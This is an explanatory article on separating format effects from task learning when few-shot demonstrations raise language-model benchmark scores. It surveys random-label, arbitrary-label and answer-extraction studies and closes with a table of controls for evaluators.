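In case A, accuracy on the 690 questions with a valid response in both runs rises from 70.0% to 76.1%. In case B, it stays at 70.0%, so the demonstrations only made more answers readable. The formula gives 20.3 and 4.2 points in both cases because it uses only the totals.

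*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) describes a split that does follow each question. It sorts responses by whether they contain an allowed label and whether that label is in the expected form. For a film review, "enthusiastic" is not an allowed label, while "I would call this positive" contains one in the wrong form. The method counts the correct answers that became readable, subtracts those that became unreadable, and divides by N. For questions with a readable answer both times, it counts the changes from wrong to right, subtracts the changes from right to wrong, and again divides by N. In case A, this gives (210 − 7) / 1,000, or 20.3 points, for readability and (525 − 483) / 1,000, or 4.2 points, for better answers. In case B, it gives 24.5 points and zero.

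Under this method, every correct answer that became readable still counts as a format gain, even if the model would have got it wrong without the demonstrations. Rerunning the failed questions after a repair avoids this problem. In the invented test, the repaired scores were 70.0% without demonstrations and 75.0% with them, so the demonstrations improved the task score by 5.0 points, and the other 19.5 points came from the format. The model also got 70% of the failed zero-shot questions right after the repair, so they were no easier than the rest, which makes case B unlikely.

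### Demonstrations with random labels

The remaining 5 points might not come from the answers in the demonstrations. A demonstration also shows what sort of text to expect and which answers are possible. Researchers test which of these matters by changing one part of the demonstrations and keeping the rest the same.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Min, Lyu and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022) gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the allowed labels, so a positive review might be labeled "negative". They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models still did much better than with no demonstrations.

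Min and colleagues then removed other parts:

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random labels instead of correct ones | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random labels, and unrelated sentences instead of the task's texts | Usually a further 3 to 16 points lower |
| Random English words instead of the allowed labels | 5 to 16 points lower than random labels |
| Only the texts, or only the labels | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

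The table shows the effect of random English words when the program compared the probability of each label after the text. When it instead compared the probability of the text after each label, random words lowered the score by at most 2 points.

The program always picked the most probable of the allowed labels, so no response could be invalid. The demonstrations therefore raised accuracy over valid responses, and most of that rise did not require correct labels. In the split above, even the 5 points that remain after a repair may therefore come from seeing the possible answers and typical texts.

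The averages hide some exceptions. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, random labels lowered the score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. The result may also not hold for demonstrations with worked solutions. Min and colleagues cite later work in which replacing an example's reasoning with reasoning from a different example seriously hurt performance, while errors such as wrong equations hurt it less than expected.

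### Recognising a task and learning one

Random labels do more harm to larger models. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain this by distinguishing two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the demonstrations and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from questions to answers. Only task recognition is possible with random labels. To isolate task learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so that "negative" might become 1 and "positive" 0. They drew a new assignment for every prompt because even "0" had a negative association.

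"What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context: Disentangling Task Recognition and Task Learning" tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. When the demonstrations' labels were picked at random from the real ones, scores barely changed with larger models or more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight of these demonstrations. When each real label was consistently replaced with an arbitrary one, such as a number, small models barely improved with more demonstrations, but large ones kept improving. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the real labels. Models learned more slowly on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

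A shot curve is therefore consistent with recognition if it levels off after a few demonstrations and with learning if it keeps rising. But the shape alone is weak evidence, because the valid-response rate can also keep rising. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might link the arbitrary numbers back to concepts it already knows, which would be a more elaborate kind of recognition.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used a harsher control, reversing every label in the demonstrations but scoring the answers against the true labels. On a two-label task, a model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its normal score, while one that follows them falls below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Always reversing its usual answers would have lowered its score to 9.7%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels.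 Small models' scores hardly changed, and those of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. That helps explain the results of Min and colleagues, whose largest model was GPT-3. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse.

Instruction tuning complicates the random-label test. With every label reversed, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but that of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points. Instruction tuning had made the model better at learning a mapping from inputs to labels, but the model also relied more on the ordinary meaning of words. A chat model that ignores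 wrong labels may therefore still be able to learn from correct ones, and arbitrary labels are a better test of whether it can.

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities competed during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse few-shot performance.

### Demonstrations from another task

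Random labels suit tasks with a short list of possible answers. For open-ended questions, an evaluator can use demonstrations from a different task whose answers have the same form. For example, the prompt could include the question "How many letters are in 'garden'?" with the answer "6" before the question about Mia's pages. This demonstrates that a bare number follows "Answer:" without giving any information about word problems. If such examples help as much as solved word problems, the gain doesn't depend on information about the scored task.

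*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that worked solutions help less when they answer a different type of question from the one being scored. The matching examples may have supplied something useful, or the mismatched ones may have misled the model. A zero-shot run helps to distinguish between these explanations, because if the model scores lower with mismatched examples than with none, those examples did harm.

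The zero-shot prompt also has to include any instruction that the demonstrations convey indirectly. Worked solutions show the model that it should reason before answering. Kojima and colleagues found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could do much of the same work. These are the percentages of correct answers for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K and an easier set of arithmetic problems, MultiArith:

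| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight demonstrations with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight demonstrations with worked solutions | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 75.3 points on MultiArith, but the added sentence alone accounts for 61.0 of those points, leaving 14.3 for the demonstrations. On GSM8K, the sentence accounts for 30.3 of 38.3 points. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would attribute all of these gains to the demonstrations.

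A small change to the wording that introduces the answer can affect the score nearly as much. On a test that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several possible flips, the model scored 12.8% zero-shot with one wording and 53.8% with "The answer is". Guessing would get about half of these questions right if the answers are balanced, so the lower score probably reflects answers in an unexpected form. If an evaluator had used only the first wording and then added demonstrations that corrected the answer format, they could have mistaken the higher score for better reasoning.

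### The GSM8K scorer that missed boxed answers

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that an error in answer extraction had made demonstrations look useful for mathematics. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. But common GSM8K scoring programs, including the one in the evaluation framework OpenCompass, took the last number in the response as the answer. In one zero-shot response, the model put the correct answer, 6, in the box, but the program extracted 12.

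With the original program, few-shot prompts consistently scored higher than zero-shot prompts. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot scores in that comparison. But they had corrected only the zero-shot scores, and correcting the few-shot scores might have raised those too. They later ran a fairer test, using the corrected program for every prompt.

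Before that, they masked parts of eight demonstrations to see which parts had raised scores under the original scoring program. They first replaced the questions with "xxx", then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Scores fell with each step and returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level once everything was masked. Keeping only the closing phrase still helped, which supports the idea that the demonstrations taught the models how to end a response. But because the original program scored these runs, the drops combine changes in reasoning with changes in how often the program could read the answers, so they can't show that the worked reasoning was useless.

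With the corrected program, Cheng and colleagues compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing eight demonstrations. They chose the demonstrations by seven methods, including random choice, similarity to the question and complexity of the solution. The models included Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 versions with up to 72 billion parameters. On both GSM8K and MATH, accuracy with demonstrations was usually about the same as without them, or lower. When they varied the number of demonstrations, the only gains were around 0.2 points on GSM8K, or about three of its 1,319 questions.

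Better demonstrations changed little, although solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, generally worked better than the standard ones. In a few cases they also beat the zero-shot prompt, as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH. But replacing half of the words in the solutions with "XXX", or shuffling them, usually made little difference.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly ignore the demonstrations. They also cite the low attention scores on them, but this is weaker evidence because a model can use information that gets little attention. Their error counts suggest that the demonstrations did affect the answers. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong zero-shot and 182 wrong with eight demonstrations, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. So the demonstrations, or simply the change of prompt, corrected 92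 answers and made 91 wrong. In a paired comparison, the gain is 0.1 points, with an interval from about −1.9 to 2.1. Any effect on accuracy is therefore probably smaller than about 2 points, even though many answers changed.

Even with the corrected program, demonstrations significantly raised accuracy for three weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Cheng and colleagues think these models lacked ways of reasoning that newer ones had learned in training, so the worked steps gave them something they couldn't produce alone. That is plausible, but a weak model may also fail to use the box until it sees an example, so part of the gain could come from the format. The study doesn't report the valid-response rates needed to check this. Size alone doesn't determine whether demonstrations help, because Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them.

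### How far this reaches beyond mathematics

Cheng and colleagues tested only mathematics, on which recent models have been trained heavily, and their prompt already specified the answer format. Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) ran an older test on other tasks in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*. Chat models often began zero-shot answers with phrases like "Sure! I can help you with that", which automatic scoring handles badly, so they added instructions about the output format and compared zero-shot with four-shot prompts again.

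These instructions largely removed the advantage of demonstrations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tests of finding an answer in a passage. Both models did better with the instructions and no demonstrations than with the original prompt and four demonstrations. The advantage shrank less on two classification tests, perhaps because a model can more easily produce a label from a fixed list. Llama 2-Chat still needed demonstrations in most languages, so an instruction is a fair replacement for demonstrations only if the model follows it well.

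Zhang and colleagues also combined the instructions with wrong answers in the demonstrations. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on the passage test XQuAD with four demonstrations.

| Model | Prompt | Correct answers | Random answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | 73.2 | 63.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4 | With format instructions | 79.3 | 79.8 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 68.2 | 62.7 | 5.5 |
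| GPT-3.5 | With format instructions | 72.2 | 69.9 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat | Original | 38.9 | 33.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2-Chat | With format instructions | 43.8 | 38.6 | 5.2 |

With the original prompt, GPT-4 scored 9.6 points lower when the demonstrations had wrong answers instead of correct ones. The loss disappeared when the prompt explained the answer format, so the wrong answers had probably made the format unclear. Unless the prompt already states the format, readers can therefore mistake a loss on a random-label test for evidence that the model learns the task from correct examples. The four correct demonstrations hadn't fully taught the format, since adding the instructions raised GPT-4's score by 6.1 points.

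The base models in the study behaved very differently. On the same test, random answers lowered Llama 2's score by 26.7 points and the multilingual model XGLM's by 24.6. On classification, random labels mostly had little effect on any of the models.

A flat curve is much less likely when only the demonstrations contain the information needed for the answer. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tests this with randomly generated rules, which a model is unlikely to have seen before. Each rule is a machine with three internal states that reads the letters a, b and c and outputs 0 or 1 after each. For example, one rule outputs 1 whenever the number of a's so far is even, so "abca" gives 0, 0, 0, 1. The model sees 29 letters with their outputs and must give the output for the next letter.

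GPT-5 was right 83.6% of the time. Always giving the more common output would have scored 68.9%, so GPT-5 got useful information from the examples. But a simple program that finds earlier stretches matching the last few symbols and copies what came next scored 93.5%, so the examples contained enough information for a much better score. GPT-5 needed a description to make good use of that information. It scored 96.7% when the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the outputs and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

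Gupta and colleagues left unreadable answers out of the denominator, so these accuracies cover only valid responses. Also, only 78,786 machines of this size exist, and some may have appeared in the training data.

These results suggest that the finding by Cheng and colleagues extends to tasks a model already knows and formats a sentence can describe. It doesn't extend to new rules or to private labels, such as a company's own categories for customer messages. In the tests with up to 151 labels described earlier, more demonstrations improved accuracy even though every response was valid.

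### Format and task inside the model

Format and task may not be separate inside the model either. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested this by changing activations, the numbers that a model computes for each token in the prompt. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 3B and simple tasks, each shown with five demonstrations. In the uppercase task, the model turns "cat" into "CAT", and in the repetition task it writes "cat cat". They recorded the activations from prompts for the uppercase task and put them into a prompt for the repetition task. If the model then wrote "CAT", the uppercase task had transferred.

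Replacing the activations at a single token never transferred the task in any of the model's 28 layers. Replacing them at all the demonstrations' answers in layer 8 transferred it in 94% of cases, while replacing them at all the demonstrations' questions never did. The information about the task was therefore spread across the answers.

Transfer also depended heavily on the format of those answers. It fell to zero when the two tasks' answers differed only by a full stop, as in "CAT" and "CAT.", and it was also zero between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five". But when the task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative, transfer stayed at 95% to 100% after the labels were changed to "good" and "bad".

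Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template for the output rather than an abstract task, but their evidence better fits a mixture of the two. The transferred activations made the model write "CAT", and a template for one word wouldn't specify capital letters. Transfer was also limited, averaging 16.7% across all 56 pairs of tasks and falling below 10% in 40 of them. The tasks were very simple, and the largest model had 3 billion parameters. Still, if a small model combines the operation and the answer format in this way, a control that changes only the format may also change how well the model identifies the task.

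### A gain from repeating the question

Demonstrations may also help without teaching either the task or the format. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions that combine two facts, such as the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. With no demonstrations, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when the prompt stated the question once and 84.7% when it stated the question five times. Adding ten demonstrations to the repeated question raised the score to 85.7%.

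Ten demonstrations added only one point once the question was repeated. Greenblatt concludes that repeats can replace a few-shot prompt on this test, but doesn't know why. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with repeats alone than with repeats and demonstrations together. A repeated question contains no solved examples, so a model can't learn from it how questions map to answers.

The format might explain part of the gain if many of the zero-shot answers were unreadable, and Greenblatt doesn't report the valid-response rate. But an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, makes it unlikely that repeating the problem helps only by fixing the answer format. The prompt in that post already included ten demonstrations and an instruction to give just a number, and Greenblatt began the response with "Answer:". Stating each problem five times still raised Opus 4.5's accuracy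 on competition mathematics from 45.2% to 51.2%.

Text with no information about the problem worked about as well. Counting from 1 to 300 after the problem gave 51.0%, and 300 words of dummy Latin text gave 51%. This suggests that the model uses the extra tokens to do more computation before it answers. Not every model can do this. On generated arithmetic problems, five repeats raised Opus 4.5 from 46.2% to 59.9%, but GPT-4.1 stayed at about 15%.

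Extra computation can't explain the benefit of demonstrations in the same way. A language model processes its prompt in order, so it can't start working on the scored question while processing the demonstrations that precede it. Greenblatt's results don't show whether demonstrations and repeats raise accuracy in different ways or both lead the model to make better use of facts it already knows.

In tests that forbid chain-of-thought reasoning, demonstrations can also help a model follow that rule. Greenblatt always gave Gemini models 20 demonstrations because this greatly reduced how often they reasoned anyway, and responses with reasoning counted as wrong. An evaluator should therefore count such responses separately for each number of demonstrations, since having fewer of them would raise the score even if the model got no better at the task.

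### Matching results to conclusions

The controls are most useful when run in a fixed order, starting with the one that tests the simplest explanation. The evaluator uses the same scored questions throughout, includes a format instruction in every prompt, and extracts answers with an extractor that people have checked. In the table, "k-shot" means the score with correct demonstrations from the scored task.

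| Condition to run | Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot after repairs and a format instruction | As high as k-shot | The demonstrations supplied the format, with no sign that they improved the task |
| The same | Still below k-shot | The demonstrations raise accuracy, for a reason not yet known |
| Zero-shot with the question repeated | As high as k-shot | The model can reach this score without solved examples, and the cause remains open |
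| Demonstrations from another task with the same answer form | As high as k-shot | The gain doesn't depend on examples of this task |
| Demonstrations with random labels | As high as k-shot, and above those from another task | The model recognises the task from the texts and possible answers |
| The same | Below k-shot | Correct pairs of questions and answers matter |
| Demonstrations with arbitrary labels | Above guessing, and rising with k | The model can learn a new mapping from the demonstrations |

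Success with arbitrary labels shows that the model can learn a mapping from the demonstrations, but it may still rely on recognizing the task when the labels are ordinary. If repaired zero-shot and k-shot scores are equal, the demonstrations may still be helping on some questions and hurting on others, as they did for Llama 3.1 8B.

A finding of no difference also needs an error bar. Suppose the evaluator of the invented test gets 70.0% from the repaired zero-shot prompt, 71.0% with demonstrations from another task, 74.0% with random answer letters and 75.0% with correct ones. Switching from random to correct letters fixed 55 wrong answers and spoiled 45 right ones. The paired interval for that one-point difference runs from about −1.0 to 3.0, so the evaluator can't tell whether the correct letters mattered. Switching from the other task's demonstrations to those with random letters improved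 75 answers and made 45 worse, a difference of 3.0 points with an interval from 0.9 to 5.1. If other sets of demonstrations give similar results, the evaluator can report that 19.5 of the 24.5 points came from the format and about 3 from recognising the task, with no clear evidence that the model learned from the answers in the demonstrations.
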